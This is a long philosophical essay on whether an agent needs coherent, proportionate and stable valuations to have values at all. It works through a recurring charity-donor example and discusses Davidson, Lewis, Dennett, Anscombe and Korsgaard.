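# Coherent valuations as a condition for having values, principles and stable goals

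## What it means to hold values, and how valuations can fail to fit together

In the philosophy of value, an agent's valuations are coherent when they fit together. An agent is anything that chooses, whether a person, a company or a machine. A valuation is any favourable, unfavourable or comparative attitude towards something, stated or not. Liking coffee is a valuation, and so is ranking one charity above another. Valuations can clash. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or care about a trifle roughly as much as a catastrophe. Some philosophers think such a person has values but holds them badly, while others think that past a certain point she has no values at all. The dispute began over human beings and has recently spread to language models, whose choices researchers can collect by the thousand.

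To distinguish the terms, we can imagine a donor who says that relieving suffering is what matters. She gives money to charities that dig wells and build libraries in poor districts.

### Wanting, valuing and holding a principle

A person can want something without valuing it. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player places no value on injuring his opponent, not even a small value that his other reasons outweigh. More often, a person does value what she wants, but wants it more strongly than she values it. For example, the donor may pass a jeweller's and want a bracelet more than she wants this month's wells, while still thinking the wells are worth more.

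It is harder to say what valuing adds. Watson tied it to judgement. He held that a person's values are the principles and ends that the person, in a cool and honest moment, "articulates as definitive of the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, reports that Watson later came to think he had conflated valuing with judging good, since people can judge a thing good and stay unmoved by it. Samuel Scheffler, whose account Kubala examines, therefore sets four conditions for valuing a thing: believing that it is good, being susceptible to emotions about it, regarding those emotions as appropriate, and being disposed to treat facts about it as reasons for acting. Kubala thinks this is too strict, because a person can meet the last three conditions without the first. For example, a viewer can be devoted to a trashy television show, feel sad when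 it is cancelled, consider the sadness appropriate, and still deny that the show has any worth.

On either account, the donor saying that relief matters does not settle whether she values it. Her feelings and choices also count, and they may not agree with what she says.

A principle is a general commitment to treat like cases alike, including cases not yet met. The donor's fondness for the library in her home town is a valuation, but it commits her to nothing about other libraries. The principle "Give where the money relieves the most suffering" applies even to charities that don't exist yet. A scheme of goals is a set of aims ordered well enough to settle what the agent should do when they conflict. This is close to Watson's "valuational system", the set of considerations that, combined with a person's factual beliefs, yields a judgement about what to do, all things considered. Watson conceded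 that a fully articulate life-plan is something of a fiction for most people, so real schemes of goals have gaps.

### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

Most of the formal work on coherence concerns preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "the agent prefers A to B". Theorists usually require preferences to be complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the agent finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, she also finds A at least as good as C. An agent with incomplete preferences leaves some pairs of options unranked, which is different from being indifferent between them. For example, if a donor is indifferent between two projects, a small bonus added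 to either should make her prefer it, but the bonus may not have that effect if she has never managed to compare them.

When preferences are orderly enough, a utility function can represent them. This is an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that the agent prefers the outcome with the higher number:

A ≻ B if and only if u(A) > u(B)

The curly sign means "the agent prefers A to B", and u(A) is the number assigned to A, which need not measure pleasure or usefulness. The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* state the theorem that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Circular preferences rule it out. If the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the numbers would have to decrease from A to B to C, but C's number would also have to exceed A's.

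So far the numbers represent only a ranking, which scores of 1, 2 and 3 do as well as scores of 1, 2 and 1,000. To measure strength of preference, theorists from Frank Ramsey onwards have used gambles, taking a gamble's utility to be the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Two donors may both rank 10,000 wells above 10, and 10 above none, but differ in how strongly they prefer the larger project. If no wells has a utility of zero, a donor who is indifferent between 10 wells for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 gives the larger project a thousand times the weight of the smaller. A donor who would give up the 10 wells only for a better than 96 percent chance of the 10,000 gives the larger project about 4 percent more weight.

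### One donor, three records

Suppose first that the donor's recorded preferences are circular. She prefers 10 wells to a library, the library to 20 wells, and 20 wells to 10. She gives the same answers every month, and when she prices wells on their own, she sensibly offers $100 for 10 and $200 for 20. But her choices place the library's worth below that of 10 wells and also above that of 20. Her valuations are inconsistent, meaning that no single ranking can satisfy them all.

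Intelligent people can get into such a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cycles that arise because a different feature decides each comparison. The donor might think of thirst when she compares 10 wells with the library, of upkeep costs when she compares the library with 20 wells, and of the number of people served when she compares 10 wells with 20.

The best-known argument that a circle is a defect is the money pump. Suppose she has a pledge for 10 wells, and a broker offers to change it to 20 wells for a dollar. She accepts because she prefers 20. For another dollar he changes the 20 wells to the library, and for a third he changes the library to 10 wells. She has her original pledge again and is $3 poorer, though she preferred every trade. The argument works only if she can combine projects with money and if, at every step, some fee is small enough for her to accept,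 whatever she has already paid. Critics dispute both assumptions.

Suppose instead that she gives $100 for 10 wells and $104 for 10,000, every month. Her ranking is complete and transitive, a utility function represents it, and no broker can lead her through a cycle of trades. Yet if each well serves 500 people, she pays 2 cents a head to help 5,000 people and about two thousandths of a cent a head to help 5 million. This is disproportion, meaning that the weight she gives a project does not vary with the amount of what matters. Experimenters have found similar patterns in real respondents. Transitivity constrains the order in which she ranks the projects but not how much more she values one than another, so a transitive ranking can be wildly disproportionate.

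In the last variant, she counts the library as worth 15 wells in January, 25 in February and 5 in March. Each month her ranking is transitive and the value she gives wells scales with their number, so 20 are always worth twice as much as 10. But she lacks stability, which means keeping the same valuations across time, wording, setting and pressure. She would also lack it if she changed her mind whenever the charity reworded its leaflet.

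But the donor's ranking can change without a change in her valuations. If she had learned in February that the library would run classes on treating infant diarrhoea, she could have moved it up the list while caring about relief just as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes preference changes caused by new beliefs from those caused by new basic evaluations. Only the second kind makes the donor unstable in the relevant sense.

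Instability can also be mistaken for inconsistency. An observer who asked the shifting donor one question a month would hear in January that she prefers 20 wells to 10, in February that she prefers the library to 20 wells, and in March that she prefers 10 wells to the library. These are the same three answers as in the circular record, but she never held all three preferences at the same time. To tell instability from inconsistency, the observer has to ask all the questions in one sitting and then ask them all again later.

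If the donor with the circular record had always followed a single measure of relief, her record could not be circular, because amounts of relief cannot be ranked in a circle. So somewhere in the circle she departs from her stated reason. But unlike the flat donor, she does not give nearly the same weight to very different amounts of relief.

### Disproportion by whose measure

The flat record is a case of internal disproportion because the donor says relief is what matters, but her gifts do not vary with it. A critic needs only her stated reason and a count of the people served to establish this. External disproportion is a failure to weigh things by their actual importance, whatever the agent thinks. Lovett and Riedener (2019), in *On Keeping Things in Proportion*, give the example of someone who cares about football more than famines, and call his attitudes both unfitting and morally defective.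 His attitudes may still be internally proportionate, if football really is what he thinks matters and he cares about each match as much as he thinks it deserves. Conversely, a donor who professed to care only about the number of plaques bearing her name, but whose gifts rose and fell with the suffering relieved, would be in proportion externally but not internally.

A charge of external disproportion needs a premise about what is important, and philosophers dispute whether such a charge is ever justified. David Hume denied that reason could condemn even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. Others accept that some things matter more than others but doubt that attitudes should vary accordingly. Pettigrove's *What Virtue Adds to Value* (2022) traces the opposing principle, that attitudes should be proportional to value, through Robert Nozick and Thomas Hurka.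 In Hurka's version, if one thing is n times as good as another, it is a fault to love it for itself any more or less than n times as intensely. Pettigrove replies that good parents do not love a ten-year-old more than her four-year-old sister because the elder has accomplished more, and that a scholar may admirably devote her life to a fragment of medieval Welsh literature without thinking it the worthiest subject available. These are good counterexamples for love and ambition, but they offer a weaker defence of the flat donor, who is not devoted to ten particular wells and has said that the point of giving is relief.

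She might answer that she is paying for the share of a problem solved. Perhaps 10 wells would end the water shortage in one district and 10,000 would end it in a whole country. The weight she gives each project would then vary with that share, though not with what she named. Lovett and Riedener have some sympathy with thinking in shares. They explore the view that a thing's importance is its share of all the value in the world, so that one rescue matters less in a world with millions in need. But they think it is a mistake to prefer solving most of a small problem over saving more people from a large one, because that preference measures the share of the wrong total. Their formula would not support the donor's valuations either. It divides the value of both projects by practically the same enormous total, so if relief grows with the number of wells, 10,000 wells remain about a thousand times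 as important as 10.

Ordinary diminishing returns, by contrast, are not a fault. If all 10,000 wells went into one district of 5,200 people, most of them would be useless, and her $104 would come to 2 cents per person, the same as she pays when 10 wells serve 5,000 people. Her budget could also explain why she gives so little more for the larger project, if $104 is all she can spare. To test this, someone else could pay and offer her a choice between 10,000 wells serving 5 million people and 10 wells plus a $5 mug. She will choose the 10,000 wells if only her budget held her back, but the 10 wells and the mug if her gifts reflected what the projects are worth to her.

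### Four questions that are easily run together

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual standard is that preferences are open to rational criticism only if they are inconsistent or, together with the agent's beliefs, commit her to inconsistent inferences. By that standard, the circular record clearly shows the donor to be irrational, while it is debatable whether the flat and shifting records do.

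Whether a person has values is a separate question from whether her preferences are consistent. Calling her preferences inconsistent seems to grant that she has preferences, and it would take a further argument to show that the clash leaves her with none. Much depends on what valuing is. In *Do you believe in Deep Down*, Jahn and Beck (2023) distinguish two accounts. On the surface account, to value something is to have the characteristic dispositions to act, feel and deliberate "to a sufficient degree". On the layer account, it is to have an underlying mental state that represents the thing as valuable. Their example is Barak, who in a deep depression has lost nearly all the habits of someone who values his partnership, yet sincerely says that he values it. He probably no longer values it on the surface account, but he may on the layer account. A donor who gives erratically raises the same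 problem. As her choices become more scattered, she gets closer to falling below the surface account's threshold, wherever that lies, though the underlying state might be intact.

Even if she does value relief, it may be indeterminate which values she has in detail. Some gaps in a person's preferences have one right filling, which she would find on reflection. Other gaps could be filled equally well in several ways, and then there may be no fact about whether she thinks a library is worth 5 wells or 25. Watson wrote that a person's standpoint can leave some matters open and can even contain conflicts that nothing resolves. But he suspected that someone divided deeply enough between two standpoints has neither. If he is right, indeterminacy that extreme would leave her without the values themselves.

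One month's answers, however orderly, do not show whether her values will last. The shifting donor's answers were perfectly consistent in January and changed later.

The four main views differ on whether an incoherent agent has values. Interpretationists hold that having values consists in being best understood as having them, so an agent has none if its choices are too disorderly for anyone to make sense of. Philosophers who tie values to principles say an agent has no values if it treats each choice as irrelevant to the others, however strong its inclinations. Those closer to Hume require an agent's valuations to be consistent but allow any distribution of weights, however bizarre. On the most lenient view, an incoherent agent still has values but holds them badly.

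## The view that only a coherent agent can be interpreted as having values

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) gave interpretationism its best-known form. He thought that nobody can make sense of a creature's words and actions without finding it largely consistent. If he was right, and if having values means being best understood as having them, then people must be largely consistent to have any values at all, even conflicting ones.

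In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) argues that a belief's connections to other attitudes determine which belief it is. For example, someone who believes that it is about to rain and wants to stay dry will tend to pick up an umbrella, and if she also thinks that rain is always heavy, she will expect a downpour. On Davidson's view, a belief that lost all such connections would no longer be about rain.

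Values depend on other attitudes in the same way. The donor who says that what matters is relieving suffering must have some idea of what suffering is, believe that thirst causes it and that wells help, and generally prefer more relief to less. Someone with none of these attitudes might still send money to well-diggers, but it would be hard to say in what sense she did it to relieve suffering.

Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), compares ascribing attitudes with measuring length. A rod can have a length in metres only because "longer than" is transitive. If one rod seemed longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, people would suspect the measurements rather than credit the rods with peculiar lengths. If the measurements were sound, they would stop talking about length. The comparison is suggestive, but people's choices sometimes do go in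 circles, while rods never behave like this. So Davidson has to show that ascribing preferences also depends on consistency, which he does with a thought experiment.

### Radical interpretation

Davidson's "Expressing Evaluations" (1984) outlines how an interpreter could in principle work out what a stranger's words mean, what she believes and what she wants, all at once. The interpreter starts out knowing none of these. He could work out what her words mean if he knew what she believed when she said them, and he could work out what she believed if he knew what she wanted when she acted.

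Davidson assumes only that, given two of a stranger's sentences, an interpreter can tell which one she would rather have true, without knowing what either means. Frank Ramsey showed in the 1920s that such preferences can be evidence of what someone believes. In Davidson's illustration, a climber wants a view into the next valley. The hard mountain certainly offers one, and the easy mountain may or may not. He values the hard climb exactly midway between an easy climb with the view and an easy climb without it. So if he sets off up the easy mountain, he must think he is more likely than not to get the view from there.

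Ramsey's method relies on gambles, and the interpreter can't yet tell whether the stranger has understood one. Davidson therefore borrows a version of decision theory from Richard Jeffrey, in which people simply prefer some sentences to be true rather than others. Its key idea is that news is less welcome the more confidently one already expected it. Write P(S) for how probable the stranger thinks sentence S is, and V(S) for how welcome she would find the news that S is true, with zero for news that tells her nothing. "S or not S" tells her nothing, so the average must come to zero:

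P(S) × V(S) + P(not-S) × V(not-S) = 0

Davidson's example pairs "There is no nuclear war tomorrow" with "I find a quarter in the street tomorrow". Someone might find both equally welcome but dread the falsity of the first far more. Suppose each has a value of 1 to her. If she thinks peace is 99 percent likely, news of war has a value of −99. If she thinks her chance of finding a quarter is 1 percent, news that she won't find one has a value of about −0.01. The interpreter infers her beliefs from her preferences. If two sentences are equally welcome to her and she would mind the falsity of one more, she must think that one more probable. Further comparisons allow the interpreter to put numbers on her beliefs and desires.

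But to do any of this, the interpreter must recognise a negation and a tautology (a sentence that is true whatever happens) in a language he doesn't understand. Davidson has him look for a construction that means "not both", which logicians call the Sheffer stroke. It is enough to define "not", "and" and "or". "Not both S and S" means "not S", and "not both S and not-S" is a tautology. A consistent person never prefers both a sentence and its negation to a tautology, so the interpreter can spot the construction from the pattern of her preferences. He can then identify other logical words from the inferences she regularly makes, and sort the rest of her vocabulary into names, predicates and so on.

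After that he connects her words to the world. If she gives a sentence a high probability when and only when it is raining nearby, he guesses that it means "it is raining." He grows more confident in this guess if she is less sure of the sentence when she can't see the rain well, and more sure of it when she accepts another sentence that he takes to be about a patter on the roof. Once he knows what her sentences mean, he also knows what she believes and wants. For example, her preference for one string of sounds over another may turn out to be a preference for 10 wells over a library.

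Davidson wanted to know what sort of pattern in a creature's attitudes makes it possible to understand the creature at all. He did not suppose that anyone learns a language by this method. The interpreter relies on the stranger's consistency at every stage. If her preferences among sentences go in a circle, no values of V fit them. If she regularly welcomes both a sentence and its negation, the interpreter can't identify her word for "not". He can allow for a few slips, but he can identify them only after finding her consistent in most things.

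### The two parts of charity

Davidson, following W. V. O. Quine and Neil Wilson, called the interpreter's policy the principle of charity. In *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Lillehammer separates its two parts, using Davidson's labels. The principle of coherence requires the interpreter to find the stranger's attitudes largely consistent. The stranger must mostly respect elementary logic and mostly pursue what she wants in light of what she believes. The principle of correspondence requires the interpreter to take her as responding to the same features of the world that he would respond to in her place.

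Davidson requires correspondence as well as coherence because any set of behaviour fits an indefinite number of consistent but bizarre schemes of belief and desire. The interpreter could decide, for instance, that the donor pays for wells because she thinks they keep the moon in place, provided he adjusted enough of the other beliefs he attributes to her. How to rule out such interpretations without judging what is worth wanting is a further dispute. Correspondence also requires the interpreter and the speaker to respond to a shared world, which is why Davidson denied that a typed conversation could show that a computer meant anything.

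Davidson applied both parts to values. An interpreter looks for consistent preferences and starts by assuming that a stranger wants roughly what the interpreter would want, such as warmth, love, security and an end to pain. The interpreter gives up particular assumptions as evidence against them accumulates. Davidson allowed that people may differ more in their preferences than in their beliefs and still be intelligible. He also distinguished charity from the optional moral advice to read other people's motives generously, because interpretation can't begin without charity.

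The donor's circular record is a problem for coherence, but the flat record, in which she gives $100 for 10 wells and $104 for 10,000, is not, at least if the interpreter looks only at her choices. This is because Ramsey's theory restricts how preferences relate to one another and rules out no particular preference. The flat record looks odd only when he compares her gifts with her statement that relief is what matters, and he is still working out what she means by that. She may mean something closer to "what matters is doing one's bit", in which case her values are in proportion and he had mistranslated her.

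### Testing whether preferences are transitive

Davidson had tried to study preferences in the laboratory before he wrote any of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, much of his early work was in decision theory, including a 1957 book on experiments about decision-making. In "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974), he recalled an experiment in which people chose between all the pairs in a small set of options, over several sessions. They got no feedback, and the options were too complicated for them to remember their earlier choices. At first some of their choices formed circles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, but the circles gradually disappeared. When Davidson pooled each person's choices across the sessions and counted an option as preferred if the person had chosen it more often than its rival, almost no circles remained.

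He took this to mean that his subjects had had consistent values from the start and had got better at acting on them. That seems too quick, because if the later sessions were the orderly ones, they would have dominated the pooled totals, and the pooled ranking would be weak evidence of what anyone valued on the first day. The subjects may have been making up their minds as they went. Either way, an experimenter who sees a circle still has to decide whether it reflects settled preferences, a slip or a change of mind.

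There may also be more options than there seem to be. In "Incoherence and Irrationality" (1985), Davidson imagines someone choosing among a large house at $1,000 a month, a medium one at $800 and a small one at $600. He prefers the large to the medium and the medium to the small, because each time the extra cost is fairly small. But he prefers the small to the large, because the $400 difference outweighs the extra space. When Davidson tells him that he has no best option, he replies that he would take the large house if all three were available, and that he prefers the small one to it only when the medium one is unavailable. An interpreter could treat "the large house with the medium one available" and "the large house without it" as different options, which would remove the circle in his preferences.

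Davidson admitted that he might have trouble explaining what was irrational about the reply. He thought his real mistake was asking the man to accept decision theory. In his view, everyone who has preferences already goes by its principles, so anyone who breaks them on some occasion breaks his own rules. He had made a similar point in "Hempel on Explaining Action" (1976) against Carl Hempel, who treated an agent's rationality as one more empirical premise in explaining the agent's actions. Davidson replied that an agent with beliefs and desires must already be largely rational.

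If the interpreter may redescribe the options or assume a change of mind whenever he finds circular preferences, he can make any record of choices transitive, and then calling someone coherent means very little. The best answer open to Davidson is that each repair makes choices harder to predict. A donor whose preferences depend on the date and on whatever else is on the list may be consistent, but nobody can use what she chose yesterday to predict what she will choose today. Davidson did not work this out in any detail. Suppes (1985), who had run choice experiments with him, remarked in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* that nothing in "Psychology as Philosophy" and two companion essays is proved in detail, though he said the same of his own comments.

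### How values become indeterminate before they disappear

Davidson thought that rationality comes in degrees. "As rationality fades," he wrote, "our ability to describe the failure in clear detail fades too."

When the stranger says or does something that doesn't fit, the interpreter can revise his view of what she means, believes or wants. If nearly everything else about her fits, one revision is usually much better than the others. As more of what she says and does fails to fit, several quite different sets of revisions may do about equally well. Davidson accepted that there need not then be just one correct interpretation. Interpretationists hold that no hidden fact about her mind makes one of these interpretations the right one. On their view, her values are only as definite as what the best interpretations have in common, so they become vaguer as those interpretations diverge.

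Suppose an interpreter follows the donor for some years, and at first the only incoherence he finds is the circle involving the library. Otherwise, she reads reports on how much water each borehole yields, gets upset by news of droughts, and gives more when more people are thirsty. Any decent interpreter will say that she cares about relief and has a soft spot for her home-town library. He can say that she values the relief of suffering, though imperfectly, and identify where the imperfection lies.

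Now suppose that her choices among wells, clinics and food parcels are also cyclical, and that droughts upset her mainly when friends are in the room. One interpreter says that she values relief but is careless, another that she wants her friends' good opinion, and a third that she enjoys giving and cares little what her money pays for. If each interpreter has to dismiss about the same number of her choices as mistakes, it is indeterminate whether she values relief.

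If she becomes even less coherent, she gives and withholds without any pattern. She applies the word "relief" to famines and weddings alike, and neither distresses her more than the other. An interpreter could drop "she values relief" from his account of her and explain and predict her behaviour no worse than before. Davidson did not specify how much incoherence rules out having a value, but it seems reasonable to stop saying that she values relief at this point.

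Even then she would have lost only one value. She might still love her daughter and look after her sensibly. To have no values at all, she would have to be disorderly in almost every part of her life. And since the interpreter works out values, beliefs and meanings together, she would then have no beliefs or language either. Interpretationism therefore gives little reason to deny that ordinary muddled people have values, since anyone who can argue about whether their own values cohere is already coherent enough to have some.

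### Irrationality against a coherent background

Davidson held that agents must be largely rational, so he had to explain how they can be irrational at all. In his account, irrationality is a clash among an agent's own attitudes and principles, so no single belief, desire or action is irrational in itself. For example, he once walked into his neighbour's house thinking it was his own. When the neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought it kind of her, and he supposed that his own wife had moved the furniture. His belief that he was at home was false but not irrational in itself. He was irrational to keep inventing far-fetched explanations when, by his own standards, he should have considered another hypothesis.

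Davidson argues that inconsistency is a fault even if the agent doesn't mind it, because nobody can choose the basic norms of reasoning. A creature that did not follow them most of the time could not decide to reject them, because it could not decide anything. When someone accused Davidson's father of contradicting himself, he would sometimes answer, "I'll contradict myself if I want to." He could do so only because he was consistent about so much else.

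That still leaves the problem of how one mind can hold the clashing attitudes at the same time. In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), Davidson imagines growing a beautiful flower because he wants a neighbour to enter his garden. The neighbour comes in to look at it, so Davidson's desire has caused the neighbour's desire without being a reason for it. Davidson suggests that something similar can happen between parts of a single mind, each of which is more consistent than the whole. The donor may judge that, all things considered, her money should go to the wells, and then send it to the library. Her attachment to the library is a reason to support it, but it also causes her to set aside her overall judgement without being a reason to do so.

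This kind of division isn't always a defect. A donor who disliked her own fondness for plaques might try to get rid of it. Her reasons would come from her other values, so here too one part of her mind would change another for reasons that don't belong to the part being changed.

Davidson conceded that dividing the mind is in tension with charity. If an interpreter explains a failure of rationality too well, it becomes a hidden form of rationality. If he calls people incoherent too readily, he loses the background he needs to identify any failure. So the divisions must be few, and each must have some internal order. An interpreter who gave the donor a new compartment for every gift would in effect be admitting that he could not understand her.

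### Lewis and Dennett

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis asks how the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. He says he is not asking how anyone would find this out. He sets several constraints. Karl's attitudes should make his behaviour reasonable, and they should be roughly those the interpreter would have had in his place. His words should also fit his beliefs. The correct assignment of attitudes and meanings is the one that best satisfies the constraints taken together, even if it satisfies none of them perfectly.

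Lewis was less willing than Davidson to accept that different assignments could fit an agent equally well. He thought that if two very different assignments both fitted perfectly, philosophers must have missed a constraint. That is somewhat reassuring about coherent agents, but it helps little with the donor in her more disordered years, because no assignment fits her perfectly and several may fit her equally badly.

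Lewis also doubted how much charity could establish about value itself. If a creature had to want mostly good things to have a mind, no creature with a mind could be thoroughly wrong about what is good. Lillehammer reports that Lewis considered this kind of Davidsonian link in 1989 and rejected it as "intelligible and interesting, but too good to be true". His doubt is about correspondence rather than coherence, since someone can believe that a thoroughly wicked creature could have a mind and still require its attitudes to fit together.

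Daniel Dennett put more weight on prediction. Someone who takes what he called the intentional stance towards a thing treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe in its situation and want given its needs, and expects it to act accordingly. People do this with a chess computer when they expect it to protect its queen, even if they know nothing about its program. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really does have beliefs and desires. He therefore ascribed them to many animals and machines, whereas Davidson thought they required language.

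Dennett's version helps explain why incoherence comes in degrees. "Real Patterns" (1991) compares an agent's beliefs and desires to a visual pattern that people can make out despite some noise. Two observers may see different patterns in the same behaviour, each dismissing different parts as noise, and there may be no further fact about which is right. As the donor's choices become more random, "she values relief" predicts them less accurately, until it is no better than a guess.

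### A saucer of mud

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) contains a case that tests whether consistency is enough. A man says that he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose. People will naturally ask what he sees in it, perhaps whether it is a symbol of something or he enjoys the feel of it. If he rejects every suggestion and insists that a person can want anything at all, Anscombe thinks he is talking nonsense. She holds that a person who wants something must see it as good or desirable in some way.

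The man might be perfectly consistent, preferring two saucers to one and three to two, and paying in proportion. So if Anscombe is right, a consistent ranking does not by itself show that an agent has intelligible wants, let alone values. Lillehammer is less sure that the man is unintelligible by Davidson's standards. He thinks Davidson could allow such a desire if the man's other attitudes were basically coherent and the man generally responded to the world as other people take it to be.

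Lillehammer's answer is persuasive for a single desire. If the man digs up the mud, carries it carefully home and complains when somebody washes the saucer, an interpreter can be confident that the man wants it, even without understanding why. But the interpreter is relying on the man's other, more familiar desires, which show how he behaves when he wants something. If everything the man pursued were like the mud, so that he was indifferent to food, pain and company and could say nothing in favour of anything he chose, the interpreter would have little reason to think that the word translated as "want" meant wanting.

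### Whether charity secures more than formal values

Besides holding that an agent's values must be intelligible, Davidson thought that people who fully understood one another and knew all the non-evaluative facts would come to agree on their basic values. He argued that two people can disagree about whether something is "just", for example, only if they share criteria for applying the word, since otherwise they are talking about different things. If they do share criteria, there is an answer to who is right.

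Lillehammer grants interpretationism for the sake of argument and asks how much agreement follows from it. He thinks agreement follows most plausibly for comparatively formal values, such as logical consistency and suiting means to ends. For more substantial values, he finds several ways in which well-informed people could share a concept and still disagree. The criteria for applying the concept may themselves be evaluative. For example, people who agree that a compliment is right only when it will do the hearer some good still have to settle what is good for the hearer. New cases may also fall outside the existing criteria, and competent speakers often dispute the criteria themselves. Communists, libertarians and the Taliban can all say that they believe in justice, but this does little to produce agreement unless they have some way of settling what justice requires.

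Lillehammer accepts that people who disagreed about everything of substance could not understand one another. But he argues that they need not agree on any particular thing, as long as they agree on enough others. An interpreter who shared enough of the donor's other concerns could therefore find that she cares more about plaques than about thirst.

This is a serious objection to Davidson's claim that values are objective, but not to his claim that a creature needs coherence to have values. If anything, Lillehammer treats the coherence requirement as the most secure part of the argument. The objection shows that a cruel or trivial scheme of goals can pass Davidson's test if it is orderly enough.

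### Finding out about values and having them

A more basic complaint is that interpretationists confuse how people find out about values with what it is to have them. The donor may have values that an interpreter can't identify, just as a patient may have an illness that a doctor can't diagnose.

Davidson replied that this worry would be appropriate only if people had some other idea of what beliefs and desires are really like to compare with the best interpretation. A doctor has such an idea of illness, because she can think of an infection as something in the body that causes the symptoms and could be there without them. Davidson thought nobody has a comparable idea of desires. On his view, the best interpretation is as objectively correct as anything could be, even though it reads the interpreter's own standards of rationality into the other person's mind.

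But some philosophers claim to have such an idea. On the layer account that Jahn and Beck describe, the underlying state that represents a thing as valuable might survive even when a person's choices and feelings no longer express it, as may have happened when Barak was depressed. If this account is true, the most disordered version of the donor might still value relief, though no interpreter could tell.

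Davidson would presumably ask what makes that underlying state a representation of relief. Her present choices and her use of the word can't, because neither is connected to relief in particular any more. A defender of the layer account could reply that the state formed when she still noticed suffering and tried to reduce it, and that it has kept its content since. This is plausible for Barak, who spent years acting like a man who valued his partnership. It is much less plausible for an agent whose choices never had any order, because no earlier period of caring about relief could have given the state its content.

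## The view that having values means keeping to principles

Davidson thinks an interpreter finds coherence in a person's attitudes. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks a person has to produce it herself, by choosing among her desires on some principle and applying the same principle to other cases. She develops the idea most fully in *Self-Constitution* (2009), which draws on Plato and Immanuel Kant. If she is right, someone who treats each choice as irrelevant to every other has neither principles nor a will.

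### The argument against particularistic willing

Korsgaard thinks that instinct settles what other animals do, whereas a person can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. Having asked, she needs some basis for an answer, which Korsgaard calls a principle of choice. Someone who chose without one would be engaged in particularistic willing, meaning that she acted on a reason she took to have no bearing on any other case. Korsgaard argues that nobody can will like this. Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, reconstructs the argument, which she states very briefly. With its assumptions filled in, it goes like this:

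1. When a person acts, she is the cause of what she does, and does not merely witness one of her desires defeating the rest.
2. To regard herself as the cause, she must identify with something other than those desires, namely the principle on which she chose between them.
3. A principle covers other cases of the same kind. Someone who wills particularistically denies that her reason covers any other case, so she can identify only with the desire she is acting on.
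4. Since she identifies with a new desire each time, nothing distinguishes her from the succession of her desires.
5. A mere succession of desires is not an agent and has no will.

Most of the argument depends on the second step. Suppose the donor wants to pay for this month's wells and also wants the bracelet, and she pays for the wells. If only "some third thing" in her, a force that happened to favor the wells, settled the conflict, then she observed it without deciding anything. Korsgaard thinks the donor can call the choice hers only if she sees the principle behind it as an expression of herself.

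In a footnote, Korsgaard considers the reply that the particularistic willer could pick out each desire as it comes and think, "I am the one who acts on that." But the willer can't class the desire with any others, so "that" can only mean "the one I am acting on now", and she learns nothing from the thought. Korsgaard concludes that such a person is "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses".

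Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, contrasts two pictures of the mind. On the combat model, which she attributes to Hume, reason and passion compete for control. On the constitutional model, which she finds in Plato and Kant, they have different jobs, like the branches of a government. An inclination is a proposal, such as buying a bracelet because it would be nice to own, and reason decides whether to adopt it. Garnett illustrates the analogy with Canada. A pundit who demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology speaks only for himself, but when the foreign minister makes the same demand, Canada makes it, because the country's rules give the minister that role. A person without principles would be like a crowd without rules, whose members act individually without the crowd acting as a whole.

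The principle can be complex and allow exceptions. Smith (2005), in *Willing and Normativity*, points out that someone who follows a different rule in every situation, because she thinks the situations differ in important ways, is still willing universally. Korsgaard also allows for unforeseen exceptions. A principle can be "provisionally universal" if its holder will treat similar cases alike unless she finds a difference that calls for revising the principle. The donor could stop paying for wells in a district at war without abandoning her principle, as long as she would do the same for any other district where fighting made wells useless.

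### What the argument implies for an erratic agent

On this view, an agent with erratic valuations may still hold principles, provided she regards her choices as bearing on one another. Suppose the donor pays for wells in May and turns down an identical appeal in June, and a friend points this out. If she looks for a difference between the appeals, or admits that she should have paid in June too, she has a principle but applies it carelessly. If she replies that the two choices have nothing to do with each other, and says the same about every pair of choices she makes, she has no principle about wells or anything else. In that case, if Korsgaard's argument is sound, she is not an agent at all.

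Her record of gifts is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which kind of donor she is. We can tell to some extent from how she reacts to the reminder. If she apologises every time but never changes how she gives, her apologies start to look like good manners rather than evidence of a principle.

### How much generality the argument establishes

Garnett mainly objects to the second step. A person might identify with a higher-order desire, a desire about which of her desires to act on. The donor might want to be moved by her concern about thirst, and feel that this want is fully her own. Korsgaard could say that this want is just one more force in the donor, because she could step back from it. But the donor could also step back from a principle and wonder whether to keep it. Korsgaard's answer elsewhere is that the questioning ends with principles that are constitutive of acting,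 meaning that nobody can act without trying to follow them. Garnett replies that she can't use this answer here, because her argument was supposed to prove it. He thinks that in practice people stop reflecting when they have to act, and act on whatever they have not yet questioned.

He then asks why what a person identifies with must be general. In an example he takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a mother concludes that the reasons favour giving up her child for adoption, but she can't bring herself to sign the papers. She acts on her desire to keep the child, and she wants to be moved by that desire. She has no view about what other mothers should do, or about what she would do with a later child. Garnett compares her attachment to her child with the child's attachment to his blanket. The child knows that it is a blanket and that there are others just like it, but he wants this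 one. So a person can think in general terms while desiring only something particular, and it would be strange to say that the mother did not act.

The mother's attachment seems to me to have a kind of generality because it lasts over time, even though it doesn't extend to other children and so isn't a place to look for a universal law. She will want to keep this child tomorrow and will arrange her life accordingly, which already distinguishes her attachment from a series of unrelated impulses.

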